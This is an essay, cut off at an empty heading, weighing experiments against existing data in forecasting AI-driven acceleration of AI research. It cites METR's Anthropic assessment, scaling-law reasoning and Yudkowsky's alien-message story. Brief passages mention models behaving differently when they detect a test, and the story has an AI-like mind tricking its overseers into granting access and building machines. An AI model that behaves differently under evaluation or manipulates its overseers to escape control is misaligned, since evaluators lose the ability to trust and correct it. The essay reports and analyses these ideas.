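# Can analysis of observational data replace controlled experiments in studying fast-moving AI?

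## The question and its terms

Scientists can study whether one thing causes another through experiments or observation. In a *controlled experiment*, the researcher sets the factor of interest and holds other factors fixed or balances them. An *observational study* is an analysis of data in which nobody assigned the factor of interest for the purpose of the study. Chemists mostly run experiments, while astronomers mostly rely on observation because they cannot manipulate stars. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) uses both methods. Engineers train models under conditions they choose, and analysts use records of past models, budgets and test scores to work out what made the models better.

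How far observation can replace experiment matters a good deal for forecasting whether there will be an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating pace. This could happen if AI systems learn to do AI research, since they may then build better systems, which do better research, and so on. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, argued that the evidence on whether an intelligence explosion is coming is weak, that analysts have already learned most of what they can from the existing data, and that experiments are now the better source. Others reply that the existing data can still teach us a great deal, and that astronomers and epidemiologists learn about causes from data they did not produce.

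Ho and Whitfill claim that, given what people already know, the next dollar buys more if it is spent on an experiment. They leave some room for data analysis and concede that few organisations can afford experiments at the largest scale. A related but stronger claim is that only experiments will do. If that is true, it also limits how fast an intelligence explosion could go, because AI systems doing research would have to wait for results like everybody else. The question is therefore whether the evidence must come from experiments.

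### What would accelerate, and what might hold it back

The dispute concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, which is an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms and data, without growth in computing hardware. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, which would limit the speed of a self-improvement loop that needed them. A software loop needs *algorithmic progress*, the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.

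Writers use the term "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the case in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a milder case, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. The milder case would still be momentous, and it is the one that evidence can bear on.

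Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on the *returns to research*, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. Software efficiency is the capability that a laboratory gets from a unit of training computation. If doubling the input doubles efficiency, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, *r* is 2. Once AI systems do the research, better software amounts to more research input, so the output of each round feeds the next. The loop accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each round then yields more than went into it, and fades if *r* is below 1.

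Research has at least two inputs, which that account treats as one. The first is researchers' thinking, and the second is *experimental compute*, the computing power that a laboratory spends on trying ideas rather than on the final training of a released model. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. How much this slows research depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In the standard economic model, an elasticity above 1 means that more thinking can keep raising output even when compute stays fixed. Below 1, the stock of compute limits output, however much thinking the laboratory adds.

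Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the model to the same data. Compute and labour came out as substitutes in one version, but as strong complements in the other, which allows for the need to run experiments near the scale of the largest models.

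### Compute or recipe?

*Identification* means that the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value of a causal effect. Each of Whitfill and Wu's models can give a single value under its own assumptions, but they had no way to choose between those assumptions, and a reader who doubts them can do little to check them against the records.

*Confounding*, the most common source of error when inferring causes from observational data, is a distortion that arises when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, rich laboratories hire more researchers and buy more chips, so headcount will correlate with better models even if only the chips improve them.

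In an invented example, an old language model scores 40 on a test and a current one scores 70. The current model's makers used far more compute and a better recipe, meaning the model's architecture, data and training method.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Small compute | 40 | no model |
| Large compute | no model | 70 |

Laboratories changed compute and recipe at the same time, so they filled only two of the four cells. The score rose 30 points, from 40 to 70, but nobody can tell how much of that gain came from each change. The old recipe with large compute might have scored 65, in which case compute alone adds 25 points, or 45, in which case it adds 5. Or both empty cells might have scored 40, in which case neither change helps without the other and all 30 points come from the combination. The two recorded scores are consistent with all three cases because they give only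 one equation with three unknowns, 30 = C + R + I, where C is the gain from compute under the old recipe, R is the gain from the recipe at small compute, and I is the additional effect of combining them.

An experimenter fills the two empty cells by training the two missing models, then reads off C and R and gets I by subtraction. Training a small model with the new recipe is cheap, but training a large model with the old recipe costs about as much as training a flagship, and nobody wants the resulting product. More records of the same kind don't help, because even a thousand models, each bigger and newer than the last, would all lie along the same diagonal. Old records help only where somebody trained a model off that diagonal for their own reasons.

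AI engineers fill cells like these with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes or swaps one component of a system to measure its contribution while the rest stays fixed. Researchers who study people can't hold everything else fixed in this way, so they often use a *randomised trial*, a controlled experiment in which chance decides who or what receives the treatment. Chance spreads the third factors roughly evenly over both groups, including factors nobody has thought of. A *natural experiment* is an event outside the researcher's control that assigns a factor almost as chance would. If a data centre fire took chips away from some research teams but not from similar ones, an analyst could compare the teams and learn something about compute.

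The compute-or-recipe puzzle also arises at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there in the autumn of 2026 to judge whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. They found that since October 2025 scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

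Naam's November 2026 essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Spending and AI assistance could both be part of the explanation, since money also buys staff, data and experimental compute. But the two rose together, and there is no otherwise identical company to compare with Anthropic that had one without the other.

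The headline figure for the size of the effect is also uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other laboratories. Outsiders can't redo the calculations because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that its visitors found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote, "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much."

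### Who has to wait

Two parties face the choice between experiment and existing data, and they face it under different conditions.

One group consists of automated researchers, meaning AI systems that do AI research. They would work inside a laboratory, with access to its training logs and permission to run ablations. Each experiment takes time and compute, and every result they could get from the logs would leave them one fewer to run. The usefulness of old data therefore directly affects how fast an intelligence explosion could run. They can also use an idea that works before they understand why it works.

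The other party is the people who measure or forecast AI progress. Many of them can't run the experiment they would like at any price, and, as at Anthropic, they may not see the data. They also want to know something harder to measure, a quantity such as *r* that describes the whole research process, while an engineer may only need to know whether one change lowered the error rate. Existing data could be good enough for the engineer and useless for the forecaster, or the reverse.

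The forecasters also serve policymakers, who face what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

How long automated researchers must wait depends on whether progress comes in predictable, testable breakthroughs. A breakthrough is predictable if someone can judge its success before a full-scale run. It is testable if a quick check that takes little compute can confirm it. A faster way of multiplying matrices on a chip is both, since an engineer can count the operations in advance and time the code within minutes. Researchers could accumulate dozens of such improvements in the time one large training run takes.

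Other ideas have only one of these properties. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on algorithms that emerge only at new scales. Researchers would learn little about such an algorithm from a small trial, but a mathematics test with an automatic marker might confirm its worth an hour after the big run ended. Conversely, a new research direction can look plausible on paper but take a long time to confirm. Work that needs judgement can also be slow to assess. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff had to score the designs themselves because no program could. They judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

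### Measuring one model, comparing many

Most forecasts of AI progress start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks mix observational and experimental evidence, which is easy to miss.

Running a benchmark on one model is a controlled measurement because the evaluators choose the tasks, tools and scoring, and can vary one while keeping the others fixed. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software, it ran a proper experiment on the measuring instrument by testing five models on the same tasks under both the old and new systems. Two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better under the old system. This control is limited because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now distinguish tests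 from real use more often and may behave differently in each.

A comparison of scores from models released over several years is observational, because no experimenter assigned the models their budgets, recipes or release dates. The slope shows how fast scores rose but not why. A forecaster needs to know the causes to predict what will happen when one of them, such as growth in compute, slows down.

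Even the slope depends on the choice of tasks. In the same release, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling time of the horizon since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, largely because of these changes, although the set of models also differed slightly. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the other times are estimates.

### A moving target

Readings from 2026 put the doubling time at about four months. Newsroom America gives that figure for METR's original plot in a report of 20 November. At this pace a study that lasts a year ends three doublings after it began, and the models of the day can handle tasks eight times as long as those it set out to examine. The factor changes a lot with the stretch of history that one extrapolates, as the doubling times from METR's January release show:

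| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in task length over a one-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was under four minutes in 2023, so part of the rapid growth since then was in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult.

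*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's next round of evaluations, which used more open-ended and much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding. Naam says that benchmark trends mislead about real work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whereas projections from benchmarks give lengths 33 and 41 times as great. He also finds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October than those projections imply. His 16-minute estimate includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

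Even progress slower than the charts suggest is fast for anyone running a study. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November edition) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. By the time a seven-month trial begun in March reported its results, its readers would have been using agents that succeeded twice as often on these tasks as the ones it tested.

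How much this matters depends on what the study measured. A finding about how much a particular model helps programmers becomes outdated when the model is replaced, while a finding about the trade-off between thinking and experiments may last longer if that trade-off is stable. Rapid progress favours existing data because they are available now, but it also makes them less relevant because they describe systems that laboratories have since replaced. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revises a forecast that extrapolated the trend without any experiment. When the best measured horizon was about five hours, the forecaster put her median for the end of 2026 at 24 hours. A month later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

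## The case that a fast intelligence explosion must wait for experiments

The argument that experiments would hold back an intelligence explosion has five steps:

1. A fast intelligence explosion needs many breakthroughs in quick succession, with later ones building on earlier ones.
2. Researchers must confirm a breakthrough before they build on it.
3. In AI, they usually confirm it by training a model and measuring how well the model performs.
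4. Training runs take time and compute, and faster thinking creates neither.
5. So unless researchers can predict which breakthroughs will work, or test them cheaply, the explosion slows to the pace of the runs.

The conclusion is only about speed. Somebody who accepts all five steps can still expect AI to accelerate research a good deal.

The second step is weaker than it seems, because researchers can risk making several changes without testing each one. Suppose they test ten new changes together in one run. If each change has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all ten work is about 35%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 90%. A laboratory with good judgement can therefore make many changes between tests. If the combined run fails, though, researchers have to find out which changes caused the failure, and that usually takes more runs.

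### Thinking and working

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, made the general case in 2008 in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium. He attacked a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and has advanced nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly thought people who believed this had confused intelligence with work. "Thinkism" is his name for the idea that problems can be solved by clever enough thinking alone. He argued that no intelligence could learn how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because the necessary data aren't in it (Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who write about the dangers of AI, dispute this). Somebody has to experiment on living cells, which takes days at least and often years. Kelly hoped AI would speed up discovery significantly, and denied only that the discoveries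 would be instant.

Kelly's examples come from biology and physics, and they don't automatically carry over to AI research. A cell ages at its own pace, but engineers can change the length of a training run by changing how many operations it needs or how many chips share them. Anyone who applies his argument to AI has to show separately that training runs will stay long.

Ho and Whitfill write that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish and some innovations might have to come in sequence. With enough compute, more researchers can run more experiments in parallel, but this doesn't help when the design of one experiment depends on the result of another.

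Confirmation can also be slow for statistical reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists, among the real-world bottlenecks in AI research, the long time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model's performance. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting points give slightly different results, so a gain of one or two per cent may take several runs to confirm.

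Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, doubts that good ideas are predictable. His essay *State of play of AI progress* (2025), on his site Interconnects, responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes a hundred times as fast or more. Lambert thinks this could happen only if the sole limits on research were efficient computing and the difficulty of writing the code. He describes the real work as much messier, with researchers poking around in the data, developing intuitions and launching "yolo runs" on a hunch. While building the Tülu 3 models, he and his colleagues found that a small synthetic dataset meant to teach instruction-following also improved mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find. An automated researcher optimising a single score would have had no particular reason to look for it.

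Some of Lambert's case is out of date. He thought laboratories were unlikely to let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of scarce compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures, which show that the share of its research and development completed by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It also cites evidence that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. If that ability improves, automated researchers will need fewer experiments for each success, though they will still need some.

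Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes a problem that more compute wouldn't solve, raised by Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI. In Reed's view, AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience, such as choosing what to work on and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run, so an AI can't learn it from existing data, however efficiently it learns. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. He suspects the project would need months of recordings before it could begin and that the first attempt would fail. Many such delays together could stretch the intelligence explosion out by several years.

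Davidson, who expects a faster explosion, told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." He points out that humans learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs, so better learning methods must be possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. This is a good answer for skills that somebody can demonstrate, but no learning method can provide the results of a study that hasn't been done. Reed's TSMC example is weaker than it sounds because a software intelligence explosion by definition doesn't need new chips. His objection is stronger for judgement about research directions, because it can take years to find out whether a direction was good.

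### What a fixed delay costs

Suppose a research project takes twelve months, four of which are spent waiting for training runs. If AI does all the thinking and coding instantly, the project still takes four months, so it goes three times as fast. If eight of the twelve months are spent waiting, the same AI makes the project only 1.5 times as fast.

In general, let *w* be the share of the time spent waiting and *k* the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. The project as a whole then speeds up by

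1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. As *k* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/*w*.

| Share of time spent waiting | Other work twice as fast | Other work 10 times as fast | Other work infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| One third | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Two thirds | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

A threefold limit on acceleration would still allow dramatic change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate for this threefold acceleration was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records. A laboratory that waits for a third of its present project time could just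 reach this pace. To reach the hundredfold acceleration of *AI 2027*, its waiting could take up at most 1% of that time.

Nobody knows the right value of *w*. Researchers do other things during their runs, so a log of chip usage isn't enough to determine how often a run held up the next step. Chan and colleagues say there is a lack of direct evidence on how much slow processes could limit AI progress. The most important of these processes appears to be the training run for a new model, which can take three months or more. If an explosion needed ten generations of models, each trained from scratch by the one before, the runs alone would take two and a half years at three months each.

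All these calculations depend on runs staying as long and as numerous as they are now. This is the weakest part of the argument, because researchers can learn from small runs instead of large ones and can make all runs use less compute.

### Small runs and large ones

Researchers usually test a new idea on several small models of increasing size before trying it on a full-sized one. They record each model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss tends to fall predictably as training compute grows, a pattern called a scaling law. In the simplest case, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Researchers can estimate this factor from small runs and use it to predict the loss of a large one.

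In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the old recipe's loss by 0.9 and the new recipe's by 0.85.

| Compute | Loss, old recipe | Loss, new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.60 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.91 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 2.82 |
| 10,000 | 2.62 | 2.40 |

The new recipe is worse in all three of the smallest runs, but the gap is closing. A researcher who followed that trend could predict that the new recipe will be ahead by the time runs reach 1,000 units of compute, while one who looked only at which recipe did better would drop it. The three small runs of the new recipe use 111 units in total, about a ninetieth of what the largest run uses. An idea that helps only at large scale can therefore still be tested with little compute, as long as the trend holds.

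Trends measured in small models sometimes hold very well for larger ones. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, note that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI already understood the training method it was scaling up. Predicting how an unfamiliar idea will behave is harder, and a model's loss is only a rough guide to what it will be able to do.

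Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, divides algorithmic advances into two groups in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), a guest essay for Epoch AI. Compute-independent advances help at every scale, while compute-dependent ones do little for small models, or even harm them, but improve large ones. He concludes that the largest advances in the history of language models were compute-dependent, and that they account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. If he is right, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have trouble finding the next large advance, because small runs might not reveal it.

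In the underlying study, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, including Josephson, trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, adding one change at a time, and measured each change's *compute-equivalent gain*. A gain of 2 means the changed model reached the unchanged model's loss with half the compute, and a gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

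| Change to the model | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each word consults only some of the earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
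| The last two plus FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 3.48 | 1.80 |

As expected, the two changes classed as compute-dependent hurt the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. The combination of compute-independent changes lost about half its gain when the model roughly doubled in size. A small test would therefore have greatly overstated the benefit of those changes at the next size up, which is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on such tests.

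These experiments can't support the claim about the largest advances, however. The biggest is the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and every model in the study was a transformer. The authors also didn't test mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each word, and relied on published results for both advances. Two model sizes this close together are also weak evidence about a trend that has to hold over many orders of magnitude. By the authors' own definition, the larger model with sparse attention should have shown a gain of at least 1 rather than 0.96, because it reached a lower loss than the unchanged model (3.418 against 3.542).

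A comment under a cross-post of Josephson's essay makes a more basic objection. It argues that Josephson should have asked whether small experiments can identify an advance that works at large scale, even if it helps less at small scale. The commenter says that the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention were all first found in runs of about 10^19 operations or fewer, which is roughly what one modern chip can do in an hour and about a ten-millionth of a frontier training run. Figures in Sanderson and colleagues' paper support this for the transformer. The basic version took about 3 × 10^18 operations to train and did as well as a rival that had used more than twenty times as many. Multi-query attention mainly makes a finished model faster to run, a benefit that a test of training efficiency can't show but an engineer can largely work out in advance.

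Davidson had earlier noted that algorithmic progress hadn't slowed even though fewer laboratories could afford frontier-sized runs. Josephson replied that a leading laboratory's "small" experiments may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, enough to reveal ideas that a poorer group would miss. That may well be right, but it also means that laboratories find large advances without testing each one at full size.

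His claim that the largest gains depend on scale has held up better than his experiments. Efficiency gains multiply, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. By that measure, Sanderson and colleagues' estimates imply that the transformer, sparse attention and mixture of experts account for 86% to 89% of the combined gain from those three, layer normalisation and rotary embeddings. The 2026 conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a different method and similarly attributes close to 90% of the gains up to 2023 to scale-dependent innovations. The team compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture, at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated the 90% figure from their own experiments, which suggests that researchers can detect scale-dependence without a frontier run, at least when they already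 know which idea to test.

Scale-dependence would slow a software intelligence explosion even if tests took no time or compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that what looks like a steady stream of new algorithms may partly be one old algorithm yielding larger gains as compute grows. Much of that progress wouldn't have happened if compute had stayed the same, as it does in a software intelligence explosion. Researchers might then run short of improvements to find, however quickly they could confirm them.

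### Making every run cheaper

Eth and Davidson's main reply to the experiment argument is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If algorithmic progress let people train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that size. Each round of progress would allow more experiments in the next. They add that automated researchers could get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before running it, choosing more promising ideas and stopping a run once the result was clear. Research could also shift towards work that takes little compute, such as fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model, or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

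They apply the same reasoning to the long runs that produce new models. If a run takes two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could make the next run a third as long and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model. The total delay can stay small if every run is shorter than the last. Ten runs of three months each take 30 months, but if each run is a quarter shorter than the one before, all ten take about 11 months, and the total would stay below 12 months however many more runs followed.

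Whether better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments depends on what researchers need to learn from each one. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute a month for experiments, and each experiment requires training a model to a certain level of ability, which takes 10 units. It can run ten experiments a month, or a hundred if algorithms become ten times as efficient. Now suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% of the compute of the largest training run, and that run uses 1,000 units. Each experiment then needs at least 10 units however efficient the algorithms become, so the laboratory can still run only ten a month, although the models in those experiments will be more capable.

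Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates differ on this point, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on it mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs and may get better at it, but that they may also learn little from small runs about ever larger models. Eth and Davidson are among Chan's co-authors, so they still regarded the question as open a year and a half after their reply.

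Their original report was cautious too. They accepted that research would be slower with the workarounds than in a world where nobody needed them. They also thought that past researchers may have picked the easy discoveries at each new scale of compute, and that those would run out once compute stopped growing. To account for fixed hardware, they lowered their best guess for *r*, the returns to research, from 1–4 to 0.5–2, a range in which the explosion could either take off or fizzle out. They expected training time to delay the explosion rather than prevent it, though they admitted that training runs might not keep getting shorter.

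### Cells, roads and code

Their reply works only for experiments that software can speed up. A better algorithm can shorten a training run but can't make a patient age faster. Kelly acknowledged that fast computer simulations might help, but he argued that somebody would still have to check them against real cells in real time. AI research mostly avoids this problem because researchers are studying the trained model itself and can test it directly.

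Transformer reports that both those who expect a fast intelligence explosion and those who doubt it generally accept that AI would still have to wait for experiments in the physical world. For example, it might need 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Such delays would do little to stop a software intelligence explosion, because AI doesn't need to understand ageing to get better at AI research.

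The line between the two is less clear for skills that AI can only learn or prove in the real world. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose case study Transformer cites, contrast this with self-driving cars, which have taken decades because safety and practical concerns limit how quickly each version can learn on the road. An intelligence explosion confined to coding and mathematics might avoid most such delays. One that also had to produce good drivers, doctors or managers would face them, unless a learning method developed on computers worked in those jobs with very little practice.

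## The case that existing data already hold many of the answers

Soares and Yudkowsky reply to the experiment argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that fast thinkers must sometimes wait, and that minds running a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. But they think a smart enough reasoner could avoid much of the waiting, and they list six ways, only one of which relies on existing data.

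| Way around a slow experiment | What happens to the experiment |
|---|---|
| Think harder and find the answer in past observations | Existing data replace it |
| Find a faster test that is about as reliable | A quicker experiment replaces it |
| Run many quick but less reliable tests in parallel | Many small experiments replace it |
| Test many things at once and untangle the results | One complicated experiment replaces several |
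| Build a device that runs experiments faster | It still happens, but sooner |
| Build something that works whichever of the ten best guesses is true | Nobody runs it, and the question stays open |

Four of the six are still experiments, such as the small training runs that laboratories use to predict large ones. They matter for the speed of an intelligence explosion, but they don't show that existing data are enough. Building for every guess does avoid the experiment. Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of GPS satellites, which engineers equipped to keep time both with Einstein's theory and without it. An AI laboratory that couldn't decide between two training methods could likewise continue with both, but it would need compute for both.

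Testing several changes at once can reduce the number of training runs needed. Suppose a laboratory wants to measure the effects of three changes, A, B and C. The obvious plan takes four runs, one without any change and one with each change alone. The laboratory could instead train an unchanged model, one with A and B, one with A and C, and one with B and C. If the effects simply add up, A's effect is the average of the two runs with A minus the average of the two without it, because B and C contribute equally to both averages. Each estimate now uses all four runs instead of two, which halves the variance of the random error. The obvious plan would need eight runs to reach the same precision. But if B and C interact, half of their interaction ends up in the estimate for A, and further analysis of these four results cannot remove it.

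The Human Genome Project, which Soares and Yudkowsky cite as an example of people working around a bottleneck, also succeeded through better experiments. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, but it took 13. Scientists still had to do the laboratory work, but improved methods and equipment let them map most of the genome in the last two years. Even if "most" means barely more than half, they worked over five times as fast in those two years as in the first 11.

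Soares and Yudkowsky also compare software with space probes. Software engineers test all the time because testing is easy, while the builders of a probe work hard to get it right before launch. AI researchers may similarly run more experiments, at least small ones, than they need because they have had little reason to run fewer.

The remaining option is to reinterpret old observations. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions robots that learn to move in simulation, and Einstein's theory of gravity, which explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone tested it during an eclipse. The robots can learn this way because people have already measured the physics that the simulator reproduces. AI researchers have no comparable simulator for a training run. Their closest substitute is a scaling law, which they derive from other training runs.

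### A message from the stars

The classic argument for learning more from old observations is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Every second, a star becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer, and people read the changes as binary digits. Within two minutes they see that the sequence is repetitive, because each group of 32 digits closely resembles the one before. After five hours they notice that it roughly repeats every 16,384 digits, which suggests a grid. But neighbours within a row are more alike than neighbours within a column, so it can't be an ordinary flat picture.

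The stars stop changing after about seven weeks, by which time they have shown 4,194,304 digits. That is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photograph. After years of analysis, two main theories remain. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to fixed rules. The scientists check theories without new data by showing brilliant students only the first 32 rows and seeing how well the students' models predict the other 224.

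Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 digits fit none of the main automaton theories, but they do fit small movements of objects in five dimensions. Physicists work out equations of motion, revise them heavily after the third grid, and predict the fifth almost exactly. Thousands of years later, humans realize that the aliens in the pictures are trying to teach them the word "rock". They eventually work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and trick one of them into mixing the ingredients for tiny self-assembling machines. All this takes the humans half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens.

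The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein was far from using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

Yudkowsky accepts that such inference has a mathematical limit. On average, one binary digit can eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. Finding the right one among a billion equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least 30 digits, since 2^30 is about a billion. A reasoner who eliminates only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each digit needs about 72. Half a megabyte could in principle distinguish between far more theories than anyone will ever think of. But a digit adds nothing if it repeats earlier information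 or, as Yudkowsky says, if it is uncorrelated with what one wants to know. A laboratory with an enormous archive of training logs could therefore still learn little about a recipe that nobody tried.

The story shows the limits of pure thought. A planet full of geniuses couldn't determine in ten years which of their two theories was right, until two minutes of new data settled the question. The humans also learn a lot from the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments the aliens ran. The story does support learning by observation, but the humans in it keep getting new data.

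Some readers objected in the comments that the scientists rely heavily on prior knowledge to interpret the message. The scientists grew up in a rich world and can compare the alien physics with their own, whereas an AI with a few frames of video would have nothing to compare them with. Another reader replied that an AI with even read-only internet access would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge. This is a good reply for today's systems, which learn from much of that knowledge in training, but it means the AI would also be relying on centuries of earlier experiments.

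Another objection was that one image can't show what would happen if something in it changed. To learn that, you need to drop the rock or bend the blade of grass and compare. A supporter of Yudkowsky listed what a video of a falling rock might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and the colours human eyes are sensitive to. Someone else answered that the video might be too coarse to measure air resistance, and that storing each colour as three numbers loses the light's spectrum. So what an AI could learn from a recording depends on what happened in front of the camera and how well the camera captured it.

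A later exchange on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, was about how much computation it takes to extract information from data. A photograph may contain plenty of information about physics, but someone who doesn't know the file format has to decode it first. If each pixel uses 64 binary digits, there are 1,953 ways to divide them among three colour channels and 595,665 ways to divide them among five. The reply was that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so one can find the right layout without understanding the picture. That works for simple formats but is much harder for compressed video. The computation these searches need matters in a software intelligence explosion because a laboratory that uses chips to study old logs has fewer left for new runs.

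### A program that discovered physical laws

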